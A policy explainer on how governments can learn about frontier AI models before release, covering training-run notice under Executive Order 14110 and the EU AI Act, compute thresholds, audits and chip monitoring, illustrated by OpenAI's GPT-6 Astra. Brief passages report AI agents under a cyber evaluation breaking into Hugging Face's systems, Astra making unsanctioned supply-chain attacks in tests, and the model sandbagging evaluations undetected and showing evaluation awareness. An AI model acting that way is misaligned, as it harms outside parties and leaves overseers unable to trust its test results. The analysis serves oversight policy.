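# Government Insight into Frontier AI Training: Disclosure, Testing and Audits before Release

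## What can be known about a frontier model before release, and why would a government want to know it?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train such models, and each works on a new model for months before customers can use it. During those months, the company's staff learn what the model can do in fields such as cyberattack or biology, and how well they have protected it against theft and misuse. Governments usually learn these things later, from the company. They could learn them earlier through notice of large training runs, disclosure of test results, tests by government institutes, and audits of companies' safety procedures.

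How much a government should see before release is still disputed in December 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the federal government access to their models before deployment. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department known until June 2025 as the US AI Safety Institute, has evaluation agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Its British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that members of Congress are considering bills that would require continuous independent evaluation and incident reports, while President Trump prefers "self-policing".

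A law on frontier models has to define "frontier". Legislators have defined it by the developer's revenue, by measured capability or, most often, by training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) concedes that capability would be the more direct measure. But developers often discover a capability only after training, or even after deployment, so governments use compute as a stand-in. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper with 24 authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, addresses the same difficulty by defining frontier models as those that *could* have dangerous capabilities, since most of the precautions it proposes have to start before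 anyone knows whether a model has them.

### From the chip order to the release

Before training a model, the developer draws up a plan and a budget, buys or leases chips, secures electricity and data-centre space, and uses smaller models to forecast what the new one should achieve. Belfield estimated that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 2×10²⁵ FLOP to train, and thought a run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP possible by 2030, using tens of millions of chips and about five gigawatts of power. Projects of this size produce contracts, power agreements, training plans and, by Belfield's account, internal risk assessments. Chip makers, cloud companies and utilities each see the part of the project that concerns them, but only the developer is sure to know what the chips are for.

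The training run, the computation that produces the model, starts with pre-training. Over weeks or months, the developer feeds in very large data sets and adjusts the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the finished model. Engineers watch the error rate fall and save copies, called checkpoints, during training. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that regulators might require tests on these checkpoints instead of waiting until training ends. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) found that some companies had already written testing intervals into their own rules. OpenAI's framework called for evaluations at every doubling of "effective compute" (compute adjusted for better algorithms), Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. The error rate alone is a poor guide to danger because it tends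 to fall smoothly with scale, whereas particular skills can appear quite suddenly. Researchers dispute how real these jumps are.

Post-training turns the raw model into a usable one. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards successful attempts. In this phase, developers also build most of the safeguards, which are measures that keep the model from giving dangerous help, such as training it to refuse certain requests or adding classifiers that block them. They also test the model through capability evaluations, which are structured tests of what it can do, especially in dangerous fields, and red-teaming, which is a deliberate search for ways to make the model or its safeguards fail. Both produce scores, transcripts and reports, which circulate among the research and safety teams and the executives who decide on release. Outsiders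 see some of this if the company grants them pre-release access, which lets them use the model before customers or the public receive it.

Developers can begin using a model inside the company long before release, and this internal deployment overlaps with everything described above. Staff use the model to write code or run experiments, often as an agent that carries out long tasks on its own. Anderljung and colleagues noted in 2023 that internal use and small-scale trials blur the line between development and deployment, and that a company may never release some models and instead use them to produce intellectual property. Internal use produces usage logs, alerts from monitoring software and incident reports. These records are probably the best evidence of how a model behaves in real work, but they are also the hardest for outsiders to access.

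When a developer releases a model, it publishes a system card describing its tests and safeguards, and outsiders can start to check that account. Knowledge of the model is still incomplete, because users keep finding abilities that the developer missed. The stages can also overlap, as a company may release one version while a larger reinforcement-learning run for the next is already under way.

### GPT-6 Astra: who knew what, and when

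OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows how slowly this knowledge reaches people outside the company. OpenAI's staff ran internal evaluations in early August, and on the evening of 6 August they concluded that they could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

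The public heard the next day through OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had told Axios first. The company gave its conclusion without test scores, a figure for training compute or the date training started. It added that it was pausing internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, which suggests that staff had been using the model under looser ones. OpenAI wrote about government testing in the future tense, saying it "will work with relevant government agencies" and selected safety organisations.

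On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as "preliminary". The firm designation followed on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave the first scores, including a perfect result on a benchmark for writing exploits. The company briefed reporters the same day, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI published the system card and a summary, *Safety overview* (2026), when the rollout began on 3 September.

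The UK AI Security Institute published its own report on 28 September, 25 days after release. It found that in simulations Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on software through the components it relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. The institute must have finished at least part of its testing within days of the release, and very likely before it, because a blog post by the security company Socket, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, had discussed the evaluation by 8 September.

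OpenAI therefore had grounds for alarm four weeks before the first customers got the model. The public got a warning without scores 25 days before release, and the scores two days before. It is harder to establish when a government first saw the scores, because OpenAI named no government tester in its posts of 7 August and 1 September. The company was unusually open by the standards of the industry's early years, and it did slow down, but it largely chose the timing and content of each public step.

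### Runs, results and procedures

An official who wanted to know more in August could have asked about planned training runs, the results of evaluations and red-teaming, or the developer's safety procedures. Knowing about one of these is a poor substitute for knowing about another.

On 28 August OpenAI restarted a large reinforcement-learning run for future versions of Astra, and it announced the restart on 1 September. Officials who get advance notice of such a run learn its size and timing and have a reason to get testers ready, but only evaluations can show what the model will be able to do.

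Evaluations of a model reveal little about the company that develops it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about the intrusion until a week after it happened. One of the models with a key role in it was unreleased, and OpenAI has never publicly named it. Complete and accurate test results for every model involved would not have exposed this week-long gap in monitoring, but an audit might have. Here, an audit means an independent check of a developer's claims, records and procedures against a stated standard, as distinct from a test of the model alone.

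Belfield sorts the duties that governments had begun to place on developers into four groups: giving notice before a frontier run, providing information about physical and cyber security, reporting large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and sharing safety-test results. Companies promise less when they set their own commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' published safety rules, gave one company half marks for information sharing because its framework was so hedged. The company said it would "aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" if a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, and that this information "may" include evaluation results.

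### The case for looking early

The academic argument for monitoring began with the information gap between AI companies and governments. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) observed that technical progress kept surprising governments, and that convening experts each time was too slow and too ad hoc. Governments could instead measure AI continuously, as they do inflation and road traffic, by tracking benchmarks, research papers, the compute behind major results and the behaviour of products on sale. None of this required inside access to companies. Whittlestone and Clark pointed to work such as that of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which in 2019 tested more than a hundred facial-recognition systems for differences in accuracy between demographic groups. Without such capacity, they predicted, the information gap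 would widen, deployments would surprise policymakers, and governments would respond with hurried, imprecise laws. They also expected industry to supply the missing measurements in ways that served its own interests.

Clark already worked at Anthropic when he co-wrote the proposal. According to a footnote, governments would examine what a standard customer could obtain and would not seek privileged access to companies' internal intellectual property. Later advocates dropped this limit. It is reasonable as long as the best models are on the market. But when a company holds back a much stronger model for weeks or months, a government with only customer access learns about it that much later, and it never sees models the company doesn't release.

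In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues proposed "regulatory visibility" through voluntary disclosure, mandatory reporting, audits by regulators or third parties, and protection for whistleblowers. Belfield described how requirements could escalate from notice of a training run to a risk assessment and eventually to advance approval. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) recommended that developers tell trusted outsiders about the early components of a dangerous capability when they first identify them, before deployment. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) goes furthest. It proposes mandatory reports of capabilities and incidents at a minimum, with staff interviews and resident inspectors like those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as further options. The industry's nearest equivalent to a resident inspector is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer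 with continuing access to its models, staff and records.

Proposals began to cover developers' internal work with the realisation that a model can cause harm before release. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a thief may take the weights of an internally deployed model, an employee may misuse it, or a sufficiently capable system may escape control before its training is complete. In 2021 much of this was conjecture. Since then, in the Hugging Face intrusion, models under test, one of them unreleased, have damaged an outside party, and OpenAI itself now writes that the danger of unauthorised actions by a model applies to internal development as well as external deployment. There is less public evidence about theft. Belfield, using a five-level security scale from the research institute RAND, judged in 2024 that no company met level three, at which a developer could probably stop criminal syndicates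 and disloyal insiders. OpenAI has since reported encrypting Astra's checkpoints and isolating its development environment more strictly. It is hard to judge from a company's announcement whether these measures would stop a determined state.

Early knowledge of a model matters more because its release may be impossible to reverse. A developer that serves a model from its own computers can withdraw it or tighten its safeguards overnight, but nobody can recall weights once they have spread outside the company. In 2023 Meta gave researchers restricted access to the weights of its model LLaMA, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. Barnett adds that the problem starts earlier, when training ends. Developing a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes a single cluster of a few. The weights of the largest open models fill about one terabyte,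 and ordinary training leaves copies and checkpoints on many machines. A company that deleted a dangerous model might therefore be unable to prove that no copy survived. If that is right, the only dependable time to intervene is before or during training, and a government that first learns of a model at its release is too late.

Barnett's argument is strongest for readers who share his premise that governments may one day need to halt AI development altogether. His employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long warned of human extinction. Defenders need time whether or not one accepts that premise. During one of OpenAI's tests, Astra found and used two previously unknown software flaws, which the company then began reporting to the software's maintainers. Maintainers have to write a fix, and users have to install it, before attackers get a similar tool. Anderljung and colleagues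 drew the parallel with security researchers who keep a vulnerability secret until the vendor has a patch. Officials who know in early August what is coming in September can warn hospitals and power companies, which helps if the warning reaches people who can act on it.

Lawmakers need evidence too, and the spring of 2026 looks much like the surprise that Whittlestone and Clark had predicted. In April Anthropic gave a restricted release to Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. An administration committed to deregulation then briefly explored government review before deployment, as CSIS recounts. In June it settled on the voluntary scheme, and on 12 June it issued an export-control directive that blocked non-US citizens from accessing Mythos and a sister model. Steadier information would have given officials more than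 a few weeks to think about these decisions, though it might not have changed any of them.

### Objections and replies

Many lawyers and legislators would rather regulate uses than models. They argue that harm happens in hospitals, banks and hiring offices, which regulators already understand, and that the same ability can be harmless or harmful depending on who uses it. Anderljung and colleagues agree that the user matters, noting that copywriting ability can serve a company's internal memos or a propagandist. They reply that rules for particular sectors bind only those who can be regulated, whereas the worst uses of a general-purpose model would come from criminals and hostile states. This reply is persuasive for cyberattacks and biological weapons. It is much less persuasive for bias in hiring or bad medical advice, so the case for inspecting an unreleased model for those risks is correspondingly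 weak.

A government could instead rely on liability, letting developers release what they like and making them pay for any damage. The state then needs no inspectors, and the developer, who knows the model best, has a reason to be careful. Barnett accepts that comprehensive monitoring of training runs may have little direct use in a regime that relies mainly on liability. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and it works only if the victim can identify the company responsible and that company can pay. The damage from a catastrophe could exceed any company's assets. Even in less extreme cases, responsibility can be hard to establish. In the Hugging Face case, the company responsible did not know for a week that it was responsible. Courts would also need logs and test records to decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, so rules requiring companies to keep and disclose them would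 support liability as much as compete with it.

Another worry is that regulation could reduce competition, because reports, audits and lawyers cost a start-up proportionately more than a large company. Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, acknowledge that regulation can strengthen incumbents, and they suggest subsidies for smaller organisations. Belfield argues that a compute threshold would exempt small firms, because only a few companies can afford a frontier training run. Belfield adds that each of these companies does one or two such runs a year, and that compliance would cost a small fraction of what a run costs.

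That answer holds only while the threshold stays near the frontier. Belfield expects the threshold to rise over time, so that it still covers only a few of the largest systems. Barnett expects pressure to lower it, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability each year, by a factor of between 3 and 60 according to estimates he cites. At the low end, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 10²⁵ in two years. At the high end, it would take less than 3×10²², well below what OpenAI spent on GPT-4. A government that wants to watch the most advanced models can raise the threshold and leave small firms alone, but one that wants to watch every model above a fixed level of danger will have to lower it and will eventually cover start-ups. These aims require different laws, though their advocates often cite the same threshold.

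One objection to official insight is that it may reassure people without good reason. Anderljung and colleagues warned that shallow audits and red-teaming could create false assurance, and the tests themselves are immature. Results depend on elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do through prompts, tools or extra training. A hurried tester who finds nothing may have tried too little. Models may also show evaluation awareness, meaning they recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. OpenAI's system card for Astra lists this as a limitation. OpenAI also found that the model, when pushed to evade its monitors, could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. Putting a government's name on such results might lead people to trust them more than they should, and might make developers less careful.

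Anderljung and colleagues respond that outside assessors need expertise, enough access to the model, and adequate resources and time in proportion to the risk, and that their findings should reach a regulator or the public. Even without outside testing, developers decide on release using the same imperfect methods, and they have a commercial interest in the result. Outside testers at least have a different interest and can try different methods. The danger of false assurance is therefore mainly a reason not to treat a passed test as a certificate of safety. It is a weaker argument against finding out that a model has failed one, since a tester who has watched a model break into a hardened system knows that it can.

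## Can a government learn of a large training run before it starts?

A frontier training run takes months to plan, so a government that requires developers to report their plans can learn of a run well before it starts. The United States required such reports from January 2024 to January 2025, and the European Union has required them since August 2025. Both used training compute to decide which models were large enough to report, and neither required developers to wait for permission before training.

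### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or had shown an intent to do so (Federal Register, 2023). The term covered broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Such a model was covered even if its developer had added safeguards.

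Companies had to tell the government about any training under way or planned, and about their defences against sophisticated attempts to interfere with it. They had to disclose who owned and held a model's weights and how the weights were protected from theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests and what they had done in response. NIST was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, use software to influence real or virtual events, or replicate itself.

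This duty covered only existing test results, so a developer that had not tested its model for biological risk had no results on that risk to disclose. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the order did not require companies to run specific evaluations or to report that a particular capability had emerged.

Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. Anyone who acquired or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total power. The order defined such a cluster as machines in a single data centre, linked at more than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. At that maximum speed, it would reach 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or just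 under 12 days. Officials would therefore have learned from the cluster reports which companies could carry out a reportable run within weeks, whether or not those companies had announced one.

The order's legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president ensure that American industry can supply the national defence. The act allows the government to demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony, including for studies of what an industry can produce. Commerce argued that makers of weapons and cybersecurity software were building AI into their products, so the government needed to know who was developing the most capable models and how reliable they were. It also wanted the defence industry to be ready for enemies who used such models. *Trump's Week One Actions on AI*, an explainer by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation,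 reports that some Republicans in Congress called this a flawed application of the law. Commerce's reasoning fits the act fairly well on supply and reliability, but a test for self-replication is harder to treat as a question about industrial capacity.

### The draft rule of September 2024

Commerce began with a mandatory survey and then tried to make the reporting routine. In September 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers export controls, published a draft rule in the Federal Register (2024). A company would have to email BIS by the 15th of January, April, July and October if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do either within the next six months. BIS would reply with questions about the company's plans, model weights, security and red-team results. The company would have 30 days to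 answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven to answer any further questions. A company with nothing more to report would still have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row.

The draft raised the network speed in the definition of a cluster to 300 gigabits per second. It also dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre, so it would have covered developers who link several sites into one system. BIS planned to deal with biological models in a separate survey.

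BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and that reporting would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. If there were 15, each would spend about 330 hours a year, or roughly two months of one employee's time, which is trivial for a company that can afford such a run.

Quarterly reporting was a bigger weakness than the paperwork. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra only four weeks after its internal finding of 6 August 2026. Had the rule been in force, the next routine report would have been due on 15 October, six weeks after the release. BIS might have learned of the finding earlier through follow-up questions about the July notice, but only if it had asked at the right moment. In its comments on the draft, the Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked that companies be required to report unforeseen behaviour within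 one week of discovering it. If the Astra finding had counted as unforeseen behaviour, officials would have heard by 13 August. The institute also wanted companies to submit raw red-team data and anonymous profiles of the testers, which would have let officials judge how hard a company had looked for problems.

### What companies reported, and the end of the duty

BIS sent its survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning the models in question. On the same day, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told an audience at Stanford that companies would have to report "every time they train a new large language model" and share their safety data. According to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*, she did not say what the government might do with the information. The White House soon announced in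 a fact sheet that agencies had used the Defense Production Act to compel the reports. Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser on AI, said regulators wanted to know that systems were safe before their public release, as the law firm Mintz recounts in *Biden’s AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones* (2024).

In October 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce confirmed that developers had notified it of red-team results, plans to train powerful models, and their large computing clusters (*Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI*, 2024). The department did not name the companies, say how many reports it had received, or describe any findings. The Defense Production Act forbids publishing such material unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defence.

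The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in its draft rule that the 10²⁶ threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so the reports on models above it probably concerned future ones, and it is unclear which models the red-team results described. BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) called the reporting exercise a pilot survey. The pilot showed that the government could get such information within a few months of asking. No public evidence shows that a notice arrived before a run began, or that an official acted differently because of one.

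President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The reporting requirements had lasted a year, and Congress had never enacted them. The rescission halted them at once, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset*. BIS had not yet finalized its draft rule, and Americans for Responsible Innovation judged the rule unlikely to survive in its existing form.

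The voluntary scheme of June 2026 starts much later in a model's life. Executive Order 14409 asks companies to give the government 30 days with a new model before other trusted partners receive it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, but CIO Dive reported that technology executives and some of Trump's advisers thought this was too long. Even 90 days' notice of a release would normally have come after the training run was over.

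### The European Union's two-week rule

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", and presumes that it does if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer must notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met".

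The last phrase turns what would otherwise be a report on a finished model into advance notice. Recital 112 of the act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, justifies this on the grounds that training takes considerable planning and developers allocate the compute at the outset. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines confirm that notice may be due before training is complete, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Commission* (2025). PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the notice must include the compute estimate and the method behind it.

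A developer may argue in the same notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite its training compute. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the Commission rejects arguments without enough evidence. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk without having received a notice, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the act's scientific panel. It must publish a list of the models with systemic risk, though it may protect trade secrets.

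The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, describes 10²⁵ operations as an initial threshold to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were then making. Belfield estimates that GPT-4 had already used twice that much compute in 2023. The EU threshold therefore covered models already on the market, while the American threshold, ten times higher, was aimed at the next generation.

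The EU duty to report may not apply to a very large model that a company keeps for its own researchers, because the act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. An American company with no plans to sell such a model in Europe would have a good argument for not reporting it.

### How much warning the rules give

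The standard estimate of the compute needed to pre-train a language model is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters active for each token, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments into which developers split their training text. The factor of six has a simple origin. When the model processes a token, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again.

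A model with 5×10¹¹ active parameters and 3×10¹³ training tokens needs 6 × 5×10¹¹ × 3×10¹³ = 9×10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training, which is nine times the EU threshold but slightly below the American one. If the developer then spends 2×10²⁵ FLOP on reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.1×10²⁶ FLOP, which is above both thresholds.

The time this takes depends on the chips. An Nvidia H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40 per cent of that. At this rate, 100,000 chips perform about 3.5×10²⁴ operations a day. Reinforcement learning usually achieves a lower percentage because the model has to generate its attempts one token at a time. The table uses a range of 10 to 40 per cent for that phase.

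| Point in training | Total compute (FLOP) | Day |
|---|---|---|
| Model crosses the EU threshold | 10²⁵ | 3 |
| Pre-training ends | 9×10²⁵ | 26 |
| Model crosses the US threshold | 10²⁶ | 29 to 38 |
| Reinforcement learning ends | 1.1×10²⁶ | 32 to 49 |

Suppose the developer sets aside the chips for this run four months before it starts. It then knows that the model will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, so it should notify the Commission within two weeks, three and a half months before training begins. A developer that wanted to delay could claim that it knew only once the total had passed the threshold, on day 3 of training. Its notice would then be due on day 17, with nine days of pre-training left. On chips twice as fast, pre-training would end on day 13, before the notice was due. Almost all the warning the EU rule provides therefore depends on how strictly the Commission reads "becomes known".

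Under the American draft, a developer that planned the whole project and started on 1 March would have had to report it on the previous 15 October, four and a half months ahead. But a developer that planned only the pre-training would not have had to give advance notice. It could have finished pre-training in late March, decided on 16 April to add the reinforcement learning, crossed 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of April and completed the project in May. Its first report would have been due on 15 July.

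The draft was also ambiguous because it counted the compute of a "training run", whereas the executive order counted the compute used to train a model. BIS included reinforcement learning in its definition of training but did not specify whether successive phases add up to a single run. If each phase counted as a separate run, neither the 9×10²⁵ operations of pre-training nor the 2×10²⁵ of reinforcement learning would have reached the threshold. The EU's cumulative count avoids this problem, which has grown more important as developers have put more of their compute into reinforcement learning.

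### From notice to approval

Officials can learn from a notice that a run is coming and how big it will be, but they may also want to know whether it is safe to start. Belfield proposes introducing the requirements in steps. Once developers are used to announcing their runs, a regulator could require a risk assessment with each announcement. It would cover the capabilities and dangers the developer expects, the developer's security arrangements, and its plan for testing the model during and after training. Belfield compares this to a safety case, the structured argument that a nuclear power plant's operator must make before building or running the plant. Independent assessors would comment on the developer's assessment or carry out the assessment themselves.

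In the final step, the developer would need regulators' approval before starting the run, as is already required for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. The run would not go ahead unless regulators were satisfied that the risk was low enough. To enforce the rule, Belfield would limit access to large numbers of advanced chips to companies that take part. A company that refused oversight would then struggle to assemble the hardware for a secret run.

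Belfield expects the extra burden to be small, because a company about to spend billions on a run already plans it carefully and assesses its risks. That is plausible for a risk assessment, but requiring approval is harder to justify, because the regulator would have to decide when everyone knows least about the model. Engineers can inspect the design that determines a rocket's behaviour, whereas developers still discover some of a model's abilities after training it. A delay of a few weeks would also be expensive for a company with 100,000 idle chips, so even a fair-minded regulator would come under pressure to approve. A regulator might do better to examine the developer's plan for noticing trouble and stopping, then let the run begin and continue only if tests of the checkpoints go well.

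### Checking the notices

Rules that rely on developers to report their own training runs can miss a developer that does not report. Executive Order 14110 therefore also directed the Commerce Department to seek information from companies that rent out computing power. American cloud providers would have to report when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity, and to identify the customer. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to pass on the same information.

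These reports would have covered only part of the market. They would have excluded American customers, and a developer that trains in its own data centre has no cloud provider to report it. The duty to declare large clusters would have filled some of the gap. Officials would have known where the computing capacity was, though not how it was used.

Belfield proposes monitoring how chips are used as well as who owns them. Auditors would receive detailed but anonymous usage reports from the largest data centres, and inspectors could later visit to check that nobody had tampered with the chips. Belfield also cites a 2023 proposal by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit. As Belfield describes it, an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to return a solution in time may be busy with an unannounced training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in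 use but not what it is computing, which protects the developer's secrets.

But a busy chip may be running a finished model for customers, as a large share of AI companies' chips do. Shavit's paper proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they hold, which inspectors then check against the developer's record of its training. Weights that keep changing suggest that the chip is training a model rather than running a finished one. The scheme needs trustworthy software on the chips and a record of where the chips are, so it could not start immediately. Belfield suggests a registry that gives each advanced chip a unique number and tracks it from owner to owner, with audits of random samples.

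A simpler check needs no new technology. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out two ways to estimate training compute, one based on the model's architecture and the other on the hardware, and an official can compare the results. If the developer in the example reports 9×10²⁵ FLOP but its 100,000 chips have been training for 60 days, about 10²⁶ operations are unaccounted for. The developer may have an innocent explanation, such as failed runs or poor use of the chips, and the official can ask for it. Electricity bills and cloud contracts would help to check the 60-day figure. The check works only on developers that have submitted a notification, and it is too coarse to catch a small understatement near the threshold.

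### What training compute leaves out

Training compute is an uncertain guide to what a model can do, even when the figure is accurate. Omaar (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to the computing thresholds in the American draft rule in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*. The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy", but chose it because it combines the size of the model and the amount of data in a single number that developers can estimate fairly easily.

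Better algorithms weaken the link further. Even at the slowest rate of progress that Barnett cites, a developer could match the example model a year later with about 4×10²⁵ FLOP, well below the American threshold. Belfield, who favours compute thresholds, concedes that large gains in efficiency would weaken the case for them. Advances in distributed training, which spreads a run over many sites and makes it harder to spot, would also weaken it.

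Distillation is a more direct way around a threshold. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model acquires much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. The Commission's guidelines therefore also count the compute used to train the original model, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). This works well when a company distils its own model. A company that distils a competitor's model through a paid subscription usually doesn't know how much compute went into the original, and the competitor may not know about the distillation.

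Neither threshold includes the computation a model uses to work on problems after training. Current models often do much better if they can reason at length or make many attempts. The example model needs about 2 × 5×10¹¹ = 10¹² operations to write each token. Writing a million tokens on one difficult problem would therefore take about 10¹⁸ operations, roughly a ninety-millionth of the compute for pre-training. This extra computation may determine whether the model finds a serious software flaw, but a notice about training would not include it.

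The size of a training run can be a misleading guide to how capable the model will be. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the compute behind AI models, estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was more capable. OpenAI had put more effort into reinforcement learning on a smaller base model. If so, an official who ranked the planned runs by size would have given priority to the less capable model.

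These failures are a stronger argument against using compute to measure danger than against using it to trigger notice. If the threshold is low enough to include some harmless models, their developers have to send an email and answer a few questions, and officials can identify the harmless ones later. If the threshold is too high, officials may never hear of a dangerous model. The EU's lower threshold is therefore better suited to early warning, provided that the Commission does not treat every notified model as equally worrying.

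### Capability and revenue as triggers

Critics of compute thresholds would prefer legal triggers based on a model's capabilities. A capability trigger would cover an efficient small model, exempt a large harmless one, and not go out of date whenever algorithms improved. Executive Order 14409 takes this approach, using a classified benchmark of a model's cyber capabilities to determine whether the voluntary scheme covers it. The EU's presumption combines the two approaches, since compute triggers the notice but the legal category rests on capability. In a footnote to its guidelines, the European Commission says it may one day use benchmarks to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose at all.

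A capability trigger cannot alert a government to a training run before it starts, because there is no model to test yet. A developer's forecast could stand in for a test result, but the developer would have a strong incentive to predict a score just under the reporting threshold. The trigger is more useful during training, when tests of a checkpoint can prompt a second, more urgent report. It also depends on the choice of test. The Congressional Research Service warns that the 2026 scheme could leave gaps if the government draws its criteria narrowly. A benchmark limited to cyberattack would miss a model that was dangerous mainly for its knowledge of biology.

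A revenue trigger, which some US states combine with a compute threshold, applies to the company instead of the model. Officials can check revenue in a company's accounts before it buys any chips, and clever engineering does not reduce it. Once a company is covered, the law could require it to announce all its significant runs, including small distilled models and long phases of reinforcement learning that a threshold for each model would miss. The trigger also does not cover small firms and universities, which partly addresses the concern about competition.

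A notice rule based only on revenue would exempt a start-up that raised several billion dollars from investors and trained a frontier model before selling anything. The start-up would still have to buy or rent an enormous number of chips, so a compute threshold would cover it. A rule that applied to any company above either threshold would be harder to avoid than one that applied only to companies above both.

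## What must developers already disclose by law?

Notice of a training run does not show officials what a model can do or how its developer guards it, so they also rely on companies' legal duties to disclose safety rules, test results and accidents. As of December 2026, such duties are in force in the European Union, California and China, and New York's begin on 1 January 2027. US federal law has no equivalent.

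### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep an up-to-date file on the model's training, testing and evaluation results. The developer has to hand over this file only if a national authority or the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises such models, asks for it. The developer must also publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model openly, weights included, do not have to keep the file unless the model poses systemic risk. The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for presuming such risk is under review, according to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*.

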